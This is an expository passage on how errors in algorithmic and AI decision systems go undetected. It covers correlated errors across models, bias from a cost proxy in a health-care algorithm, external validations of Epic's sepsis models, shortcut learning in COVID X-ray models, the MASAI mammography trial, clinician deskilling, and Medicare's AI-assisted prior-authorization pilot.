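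They then tested whether sharing training data or a foundation model raises the ratio. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source, even though their error rates were almost identical. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. In the image tests, the failures of models built on a shared foundation overlapped less than those of models trained from scratch. The overlap was also greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit by race could miss it.

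Commercial products show the pattern too. Toups and colleagues examined commercial systems on 11 standard datasets, with three systems for each dataset. On one set of spoken digits, the systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates between 22% and 47%. If their errors were independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. Improvements mostly helped people whose cases another system already got right. When one system improved, only 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that both of the others got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have fixed.

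#### Language models as second opinions

A patient or doctor who doubts one chatbot can easily ask another, but the second may make the same error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

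A medical test in October 2026 had similar results. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave 32 real cases, mostly orthopedic, to seven AI systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All seven failed on 11 of the cases. On one hip X-ray, they all missed the same second fracture. Eleven of the 32 cases were multiple-choice, and on 9 of those, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. No system expressed uncertainty in any answer that the graders failed. The cases are a poor guide to everyday error rates because the researchers picked them to defeat the systems and didn't give doctors the same test. Some of the wrong options were answers that AI systems had come up with earlier, which makes agreement on them less surprising.

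By contrast, *CGBench* (2025), a set of tests in clinical genetics, reports that when models were wrong, they tended to be wrong in different ways, although the reasoning models it tested agreed closely with one another. On 74.6% of the cases in one task, no model was right. Errors are easier to notice when the models disagree, because a doctor who gets three different answers knows that at least two are wrong, but could mistake three identical wrong answers for confirmation.

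#### Shared errors or hard questions

Some of this overlap may just reflect some questions being harder than others. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 90% of the 50 easy ones and 30% of the 50 hard ones right, for 60% overall. Both would fail on about 25 questions, nearly all of them hard, even if the models had nothing in common. Someone who knew only their overall accuracy would expect both to fail on 0.4 × 0.4 × 100 = 16.

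Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the kind of data that Kim and colleagues had used, but also estimated how hard each question was. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' answers, so a blind spot shared by all the models would just make the affected questions look hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, they found almost no excess agreement. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. The more blind spots the models share, therefore, the harder monoculture is to measure, and Jo and colleagues can't say whether the agreement in their data came from hard questions or shared blind spots.

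Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for difficulty, partly because a case can be hard for one kind of model and easy for a person. They could easily label the photographs of facial expressions that all three commercial systems misread. Whether a case is hard for everyone or only for models may not matter much to the patient, who gets no warning either way. But it matters a great deal for the remedy, because buying from a different vendor won't help if the case is hard for everyone.

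A human second opinion may not be independent either. When Toups and colleagues compared models with dermatologists on photographs of skin conditions, the dermatologists' successes and failures overlapped more than the models' did, but only the models' results overlapped more on darker skin than on lighter skin. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that language models may learn doctors' misleading rules of thumb from medical writing, and recommends testing doctors and models on the same cases before relying on one to catch the other's mistakes.

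#### When everybody picks from one list

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can also lower the overall quality of decisions. In its model, two firms hire one person each, one after the other. If both use the same algorithmic ranking, the second firm gets whoever comes second on it, whereas ranking candidates separately would give it an independent assessment of those who remain. Under certain conditions, this independent assessment is worth more than the shared algorithm's extra accuracy, yet each firm still does better for itself by using the algorithm. In one example with three candidates, the people hired were worth about 4% less in total than if both firms had relied on their own judgment. Kleinberg and Raghavan remark that such losses may be hard to notice because they can persist at a low level without any dramatic failure.

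The result comes from firms competing for the same few people, and hospitals mostly don't choose patients that way. It isn't settled for hiring either. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. Kim and colleagues found a benefit to applicants in simulations where firms shared a model, because those who got offers got several and could choose. Applicants with no offers don't share in that benefit. The missing second opinion matters more to the argument about unnoticed harm than the loss of total welfare does.

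### How much explanation could help

Even if developers published every model in full, in a form anyone could follow, all seven mechanisms would still operate, though some would be easier to spot.

| Mechanism | What a transparent model would change | What would expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen alternative | Little, unless someone tells the person there was a decision | Notice to the person, and a log of rejected options |
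| Selective labels | Nothing | Tests on a random sample of the cases passed over |
| Feedback | Little | A trial in which some decisions ignore the model |
| Wrong proxy | Outsiders could see the target and dispute it | A measurement of the true outcome, at least for a sample |
| Averages | The weights might suggest which group to check | Error rates for that group |
| Small effects | Nothing | Pooled records from many institutions |
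| Monoculture | Outsiders could see which systems share parts | Several systems' results for the same people |

Explanations are most useful for showing people where to look. A nurse who learns that the model relies heavily on pulse may think of patients whose drugs slow the heart, and an analyst can then check that one group instead of 1,024. A published list of suppliers would help in the same way. Bommasani and colleagues say that developers reveal so little about how they build their systems that outsiders can hardly tell which ones share components. Analysts can measure the overlap without seeing inside the models, but they must link each person's results across institutions, which privacy rules may prevent.

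Explaining a model's calculation adds almost nothing to the detection of errors hidden by selective labels, small effects or most feedback. With selective labels, the outcomes of untested patients are missing, and with small effects, there are too few patients in one place. The 20 deaths would be just as hard to find if the triage model were a sum of three numbers on a card. Premise 5 would be better supported if it attributed undetected errors mainly to missing outcomes and scattered records, and treated opacity as something that makes those problems harder to overcome.

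### Whether algorithms are easier to audit than people

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, concludes that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect and prove, provided the law requires companies to keep the necessary records and let investigators use them. Human minds are opaque too, and a manager who turns down an applicant may conceal the reason or not know it, so a court has to infer it from limited evidence. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine the outcome its designers chose to predict and the data they used, then change one fact about a person and run the decision again.

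In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten language models to choose between pairs of invented job applicants. They gave one applicant in each pair eight different combinations of apparent race, sex and age, and showed each version to each model 20 times. A human hiring manager would notice being asked to judge the same person 160 times.

The study also compared each model with an earlier version, from before its developer trained it further to follow instructions and give better answers. The further training made the models better at choosing by qualifications, but it also made them agree more, so the share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models tended to reject rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After the training, this share averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. An employer testing only one model would have seen mostly an improvement.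 The simulation greatly simplified the applications, but it found a pattern that would be very hard to establish for ten human managers.

Rerunning a model shows how its output depends on age, but not whether the patients it passed over had clots. Some models also give inconsistent results. Sharma and colleagues sometimes got a different answer when they gave the same system the same case on another date, so an investigator may need the exact version and settings from the day of the decision. Companies also have to let somebody run the tests. If a social platform keeps its model's weights and logs private, outsiders can audit the model no more easily than they could audit a human editor.

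Still, a shared model has one advantage over human triage at the 200 hospitals. It applies the same rule everywhere, so an auditor can combine all 5,000 relevant patients and has some chance of finding the 20 deaths. If each hospital's nurses had their own habits, she would have only 25 relevant patients per team, too few to establish what any team was doing wrong. To audit the model, she needs every hospital's death records, each patient's score and the version of the model that produced it, and no single hospital can give her all of that.

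## Clinical prediction and diagnosis

Outsiders rarely get the records they need to check a hospital's model. In 2019, a team that had obtained such records reported a serious error in a widely used commercial product.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) studied one of these products at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if the software scored them above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enroll them.

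The software used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs, but left out race. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year. Cost was a defensible proxy, because sicker people's care usually costs more and the programs are partly meant to save money. It was also the industry's usual choice.

Comparing the scores with costs showed almost no difference between Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost an average of $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. The researchers then compared the scores with diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings, and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients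 also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia at any given score.

The two comparisons differ because hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes, such as difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination by doctors and patients' distrust of them. Whatever the cause, a model that predicts spending accurately will rate a Black patient as healthier than an equally sick White patient.

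The researchers used a simulation to estimate how many places in the program this affected. They took the White patient just above the threshold and the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. The swaps raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the program from 17.7% to 46.5%.

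No real model could achieve all of that improvement, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted. The team also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. Neither model predicted who would benefit most from extra help, which is what the hospital wants to know. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

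The doctors did little to correct the error. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the program. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, their share would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score level, the share would have been 26.9%. The doctors saw information from their patients' charts, but a doctor who considers one patient at a time has no comparison that would reveal the pattern.

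Obermeyer and colleagues could find the error because they had the model's inputs and scores, knew what it predicted, and could link each score to the patient's medical records. They had no confidentiality agreement with the manufacturer and contacted it only after they had finished. Their main comparison didn't require the model's weights. The hospital already had the scores and medical records, so it could have made the same comparison.

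The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients after the team contacted it, and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients in the manufacturer's data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed only the model's target, to one that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

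### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has it. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

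In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues independently tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. They reported that 2,552 of the hospitalizations involved sepsis and that the model missed 1,709 of these. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations altogether. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

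| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (score of 6 or more) | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Of the model's 6,971 alerts, 843 were correct, a positive predictive value of 12%, so nurses and doctors would have to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83%. The 843 correct alerts overstate what the model added, because doctors were already treating most of those patients. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

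#### What counts as sepsis

Epic and the Michigan team disagreed about what the model should predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and counted it as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides measured different things. But in his view, Epic had built a model to predict the cases clinicians had spotted, at the moment they spotted them, even though clinicians sometimes miss sepsis.

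Another problem was that the first version used antibiotics as an input, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at noon and orders antibiotics. The patient's score rises at 12:15, and at 2:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A developer who compares when the score rose with when the criteria were met will credit the model with a warning almost two hours ahead, although the doctor had acted before the score rose.

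A sepsis model may have little predictive value once researchers exclude warnings given after treatment began. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Kamran and colleagues in which the first version of the model had an AUC of 0.62. When they counted only scores from before treatment began, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

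This model was secret but not especially complex. It was a penalized logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a risk. If Epic had published the list of inputs, a doctor might have noticed the antibiotics and asked whether the scores simply followed clinicians' suspicions. Ordinary testing could also have exposed this error sooner, since every hospital that used the model had its own scores and patient records. Wong, Currey and colleagues say that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

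### Later tests of Epic's models

Researchers at Northwell Health, a health system in New York, reviewed 22 independent studies of Epic's tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients, in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). The table compares the combined results with Epic's own figures for the five tools that had more than one study.

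| What the model predicts | Independent studies | Combined AUC | AUC reported by Epic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (transfer to intensive care or death) | 7 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis | 3 | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned return to the hospital | 5 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Death, for planning end-of-life care | 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointment | 2 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The deterioration tool, which is the one most like the software that scored the patient at 52, performed about as well as Epic had reported. The others did worse than reported, though the readmission model only slightly. Patel and colleagues caution that researchers may be less likely to publish unfavorable results, so the true averages could be lower.

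The sepsis model's performance also varied widely between hospitals. In one group of nine, its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. At the lowest-scoring hospital, the model was barely better than chance, and the hospital could not have learned this from the national average or Epic's figure. Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals first run a model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff, and check its performance on their own patients.

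Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the studies mostly tested first-generation models. It pointed to the second version of its sepsis model, released in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Epic has a good case. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had retrained it, and it outperformed the old version at every site and every threshold. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same visits.

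The new version is also harder to follow because it is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. If hospitals had insisted on a model that a person could work through by hand, they might have kept the older, worse version. But the two versions also differ in other ways, including what they predict and whether hospitals retrain them, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra complexity caused the improvement.

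The second version still raises many false alarms. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of patients with alerts had sepsis. To catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected.

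The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because the new version's scores are unreliable then if the patient has no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught there to about 42% (0.60 × 0.70). Many of them may have been visibly ill when they arrived, in which case the doctors wouldn't have needed an alert.

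The improvement hasn't reached every hospital. Epic told the researchers that 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals in total, were using the second version in August 2025, and that more than 100 were still using the first. That was four years after the Michigan results and almost three years after the second version came out.

#### Whether alerts help patients

The second version's own alerts may have made it look better than it is. If a doctor responds to an alert by ordering a blood culture and antibiotics, the patient may meet a common research definition of sepsis partly because of those orders. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the hospitals switched versions.

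Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the second version silently at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They compared its scores with three definitions of sepsis that hospitals and government agencies use. Of 198,494 hospital visits, 5,832 involved sepsis under the definition common in research, and the model's AUC was 0.89. Under the definition used for public health surveillance, there were 3,881 cases and the AUC was 0.85. Under the one based on Medicare's quality measure, there were 2,366 cases and the AUC was 0.94. The patients and scores were the same each time, so a hospital could make its model look better by choosing the Medicare-based definition, which counts fewer than half as many cases as the research one.

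Unlike the first version, this one performed about as well when the researchers counted only scores from before the first antibiotic order. But when they counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis, the AUC for the research definition fell to 0.75. Some of the model's success may still depend on doctors' suspicions.

A model may still help patients when it is less accurate than expected. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports that a commercial model tested in two children's emergency departments was less accurate than its vendor had reported. But after the hospitals introduced it, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average, and their first antibiotics after 102 minutes instead of 112. The death rate among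 children with sepsis fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), a difference that could be due to chance. The alerts triggered a team meeting about the patient, which may have helped even when the score was inaccurate. The hospitals also diagnosed sepsis in a slightly larger share of visits afterward, so the later group may have included milder cases.

Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that the Epic Sepsis Model might have reduced deaths. The study compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alerts, and used billing codes to identify those with sepsis. Hospitals have used the model since 2018, but there is still no good evidence on whether it saves lives.

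### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

The predictions of Epic's first sepsis model partly reflected what doctors were already doing. Models that read medical images can go wrong similarly by relying on image features unrelated to the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported models that could detect the disease from chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used explanation methods, which are designed to show what a model's output depends on, to examine recent systems. They found that the systems relied on features unrelated to the disease and failed in new hospitals. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, such features can include the patient's position and text printed on the image.

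In an invented example, a developer trains a model on 1,000 X-rays of COVID patients from a hospital that used portable bedside machines, and 1,000 X-rays of healthy people from an archive. The portable machines produce blurrier images. The model learns to separate the two groups almost perfectly by blur, and learns little else. It scores nearly 100% on new images from the same two sources. At a clinic that uses the same machine for everyone, blur doesn't distinguish COVID patients from healthy people, and the model does no better than chance.

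Testing the model in another hospital may not expose the problem. If that hospital also uses portable machines for its sickest patients, blur will still predict COVID fairly well. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that good results on data from elsewhere don't prove that a model relies on signs of disease.

In this case, looking at how the models worked revealed something that accuracy tests could miss. The outcomes weren't missing and the errors weren't scattered across hundreds of hospitals, so shortcut learning differs from most of the mechanisms in which explanation adds little. It is a point in favor of post-hoc explanation, at least as a tool for researchers. (Whether explanations help doctors at the bedside is a separate question.)

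Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", models that each respond to one irrelevant property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If a detective can distinguish the COVID images in a dataset from the others, with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, a diagnostic model could learn to do the same. This method found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. Each detective can only detect the property it was built for, so someone must first suspect that property.

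Most early COVID models probably did patients little direct harm. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of models fit for clinical use, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control* gives shortcut learning as a major reason. In this case, outside checks caught the problem before hospitals came to depend on the models.

### A randomized trial in breast screening

The best evidence in favor of delegation comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening called MASAI. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram in Sweden's screening program. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a commercial model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The model also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

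*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. This measure directly addresses the problem of selective labels because it counts cancers later found in women whom screening had cleared.

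The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported reading no worse than standard reading if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result just met that test but doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

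Radiologists using AI found more cancers at screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by a panel of experts, gives the rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Together with the interval cancers, these rates give the sensitivity of each method:

with AI, 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%;

without AI, 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74%.

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so finding the additional cancers did not raise the rate of false alarms. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings.

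Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 1.2 may be cancers that AI found earlier than the next screening would have. Others may be cancers that would never have caused harm, and finding those would raise sensitivity without helping anyone. The expert panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes.

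The MASAI trial showed that a screening program worked at least as well with a model's scores, without anyone having to explain them. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that institutions must understand a model before they rely on it. But the trial supports only a limited kind of delegation. The model's scores determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, always at least one. The trial didn't test what would happen if no radiologist read the low-scoring mammograms.

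The trial's results also apply to one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the older version to 87.1%. Both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. The update looks like an improvement, but the top score determines who gets a second radiologist, so a screening program that installs it no longer follows quite the same procedure the trial tested.

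### Diagnosis in simulated cases

Microsoft has tested AI on a broader task than reading mammograms. Its MAI-DxO system asks questions about a patient and orders tests before making a diagnosis. King and Nori (2025) report in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of simulated cases based on reports in the New England Journal of Medicine, while a group of 21 American and British doctors got 19.9% right. But as The Stack pointed out in *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the doctors were all generalists and weren't allowed to use textbooks, search engines or advice from colleagues.

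The doctors would probably have done better with those aids, so the gap of about 65 percentage points exaggerates the system's advantage over ordinary practice. But even a much smaller gap would matter morally as well as technically. If the advantage with real patients were only a third as large, a hospital using the system would correctly diagnose about 22 more of every 100 patients with very hard conditions. Anyone who wants to prohibit opaque diagnosis would have to justify leaving those patients without a correct diagnosis.

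Simulated cases leave several things untested, though. A doctor writes up a case for a journal after someone has worked out which details matter. A real patient may forget to mention a symptom, describe it badly or be too ill to talk, and a doctor can notice that she is gray and sweating before she says anything. Medical journals also mostly print cases that end in a diagnosis, whereas many people who see a doctor about a headache have nothing seriously wrong. A test without such people can't measure how often a system would send them for unnecessary scans. The sepsis models show why this matters, since most of their alerts are false even when their AUC is high.

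The choice of cases can also make a system look better or worse than it is. Sharma and colleagues picked cases to defeat AI, while Microsoft picked cases that are hard for doctors. Neither set is typical of the cases a clinic sees. Finally, a correct diagnosis helps only if it leads to better treatment. MASAI followed women for up to two years after screening, but simulated patients can't be followed up. It would take a randomized trial in hospitals to find out whether people are healthier when doctors use the system.

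### Losing clinical skill

Doctors who rely on AI may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, ranks colonoscopy and breast screening as the fields with the strongest evidence of benefit from AI, because researchers have tested AI there in randomized trials.

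In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before and the three months after the centers began using AI for some colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterward.

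A difference of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. Three months is also a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off because they were used to it pointing out adenomas. Inattention would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but a missed adenoma poses the same risk to the patient in either case.

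Hospitals often justify delegation by saying that a doctor can overrule the model, but this protects patients only as long as the doctor can still do the task well. If heavy use of AI does erode doctors' skills, it weakens that safeguard. It would also complicate comparisons between AI and doctors, because after a few years of heavy use the doctors may be worse than their predecessors.

A hospital could miss such a decline because, while the AI is running, it may make up for the skill the doctors have lost and keep the overall detection rate high. The Polish centers could measure the change only because their doctors still performed some colonoscopies without AI. A clinic that uses AI for every patient can't measure how well its doctors detect without it.

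## Automated approval of medical treatment

A patient's insurer may refuse to pay for a treatment that the doctor has chosen. Many insurers require prior authorization, meaning the doctor must get the insurer's approval in advance to be sure of payment. Traditional Medicare, the US government's insurance for people 65 and over and for some disabled people, has mostly not required it. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) reports that in 2023 traditional Medicare made 0.01 prior authorization decisions per member, while Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run, made 1.8.

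In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot of prior authorization in traditional Medicare. The pilot, WISeR, covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, a technology company uses AI to help review doctors' requests.

Patients in the pilot are supposed to get a copy of each decision, so they should know about a refusal, unlike the patient who scored 52. Learning what part the software played is much harder. BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* describes a man named Magnuson whose doctors asked three times for a steroid injection to treat his back pain. He says he discovered only at the third refusal that AI had made the decision. CMS says that a clinician makes every such decision, but patients have no obvious way to check.

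### From request to appeal

Suppose a doctor in Texas wants to give a patient a steroid injection in the spine. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the doctor sends a request and the patient's records to the technology vendor, either directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims. The vendor's software and staff compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage rules. They should answer within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient.

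The software can approve a request without human involvement. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review any refusal. The vendor must explain the refusal in detail. The doctor can then send more records and resubmit the request any number of times, and can ask to discuss the case with one of the vendor's clinicians.

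But according to CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), she can't formally appeal until she has given the injection, billed Medicare and had the claim denied. She must also warn the patient before the injection that Medicare is not expected to pay. Somebody therefore has to risk the cost of the treatment to get a ruling from anyone other than the vendor.

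The doctor may instead give the injection and send the bill without first requesting approval. The vendor still reviews the patient's records, while the regional contractor holds the claim.

WISeR delegates decisions on a large scale. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office found that the notice launching it "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. The office also found that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress first. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal, and the pilot was still running in November.

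### How many services the pilot covers

Published counts of the services in WISeR vary between 13, 15 and 17. CMS's notice of July 2025 lists 15, including nerve stimulators, spinal injections, neck fusion surgery and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS to add prior authorization for traditional Medicare services* gives 17. That figure probably comes from the same list, which has two sub-entries under skin substitutes that could be counted separately.

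The lower number reflects an April notice, CMS's *Medicare Program; Delayed Implementation of Certain Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2026), which postponed prior authorization for deep brain stimulation and a type of spinal decompression, leaving 13 services. Some states have fewer than 13 because the pilot includes skin substitutes only where a regional coverage policy for them exists.

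### How CMS pays the vendors

A vendor earns nothing for approving a request. For each refusal that stands, CMS pays

B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q.

B is what Medicare typically spends on the service in that region. The discount d is the share of claims for the service that regional contractors denied as medically unnecessary before the pilot. The multiplier q is 1 if the vendor's quality score is at least 85%, 0.95 if it is from 60% to 84%, and 0.90 if it is lower.

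If B were $1,000 and d were 3% (both invented figures), the vendor would earn $242.50 per paid refusal with a good quality score and $218.25 with the worst one. A vendor with a good score and 1,000 paid refusals would earn $242,500. If it refused more requests carelessly and its score fell to the bottom band, it would need 1,112 paid refusals, about 11% more, to earn more than that.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes rules meant to discourage wrongful refusals. A vendor isn't paid for a refusal if it approves the request on resubmission within 120 days, and CMS takes the payment back if an appeal succeeds. The vendor gets only one payment per patient for a service, however many times it refuses, and it pays for reviewing each resubmission. CMS can also withhold payment altogether or remove a vendor from the pilot.

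These rules make it unprofitable to refuse patients whose doctors keep contesting the decision, but they do much less for patients whose doctors give up. Unless an audit catches the difference, the formula pays the same amount whether a refusal spares someone a useless operation or leaves someone in pain after a busy clinic let the matter drop. Doctors have the opposite incentive, since traditional Medicare pays them for each service they perform. CMS gives this as one of its reasons for the pilot.

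### The evidence of wasteful care

CMS has good grounds for reviewing some of these services. It cites an estimate that about 25% of US health spending is waste, though that figure covers waste of every kind. The commission that advises Congress on Medicare estimated that traditional Medicare spent $1.9 billion to $5.8 billion on low-value services alone in 2022. Unnecessary procedures can also injure people. A 2019 study that CMS cites estimated that treatment by providers whom the government later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

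Medicare's earlier experience with prior authorization is also encouraging. An evaluation of the requirement for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides found no increase in emergency visits, hospitalizations or deaths, although reviewers had turned some patients down. But the regional contractors who review requests in traditional Medicare don't earn a share of the savings, so this is evidence for prior authorization in general and little evidence about WISeR's combination of AI and incentive pay.

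Skin substitutes are the clearest example of waste. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, found that traditional Medicare's spending on them rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024. They made up 83% of spending on the pilot's services. Most of the growth came from higher prices, which prior authorization doesn't change. CMS has separately cut what it pays for skin substitutes nationwide and expects this to reduce spending on them by nearly 90%.

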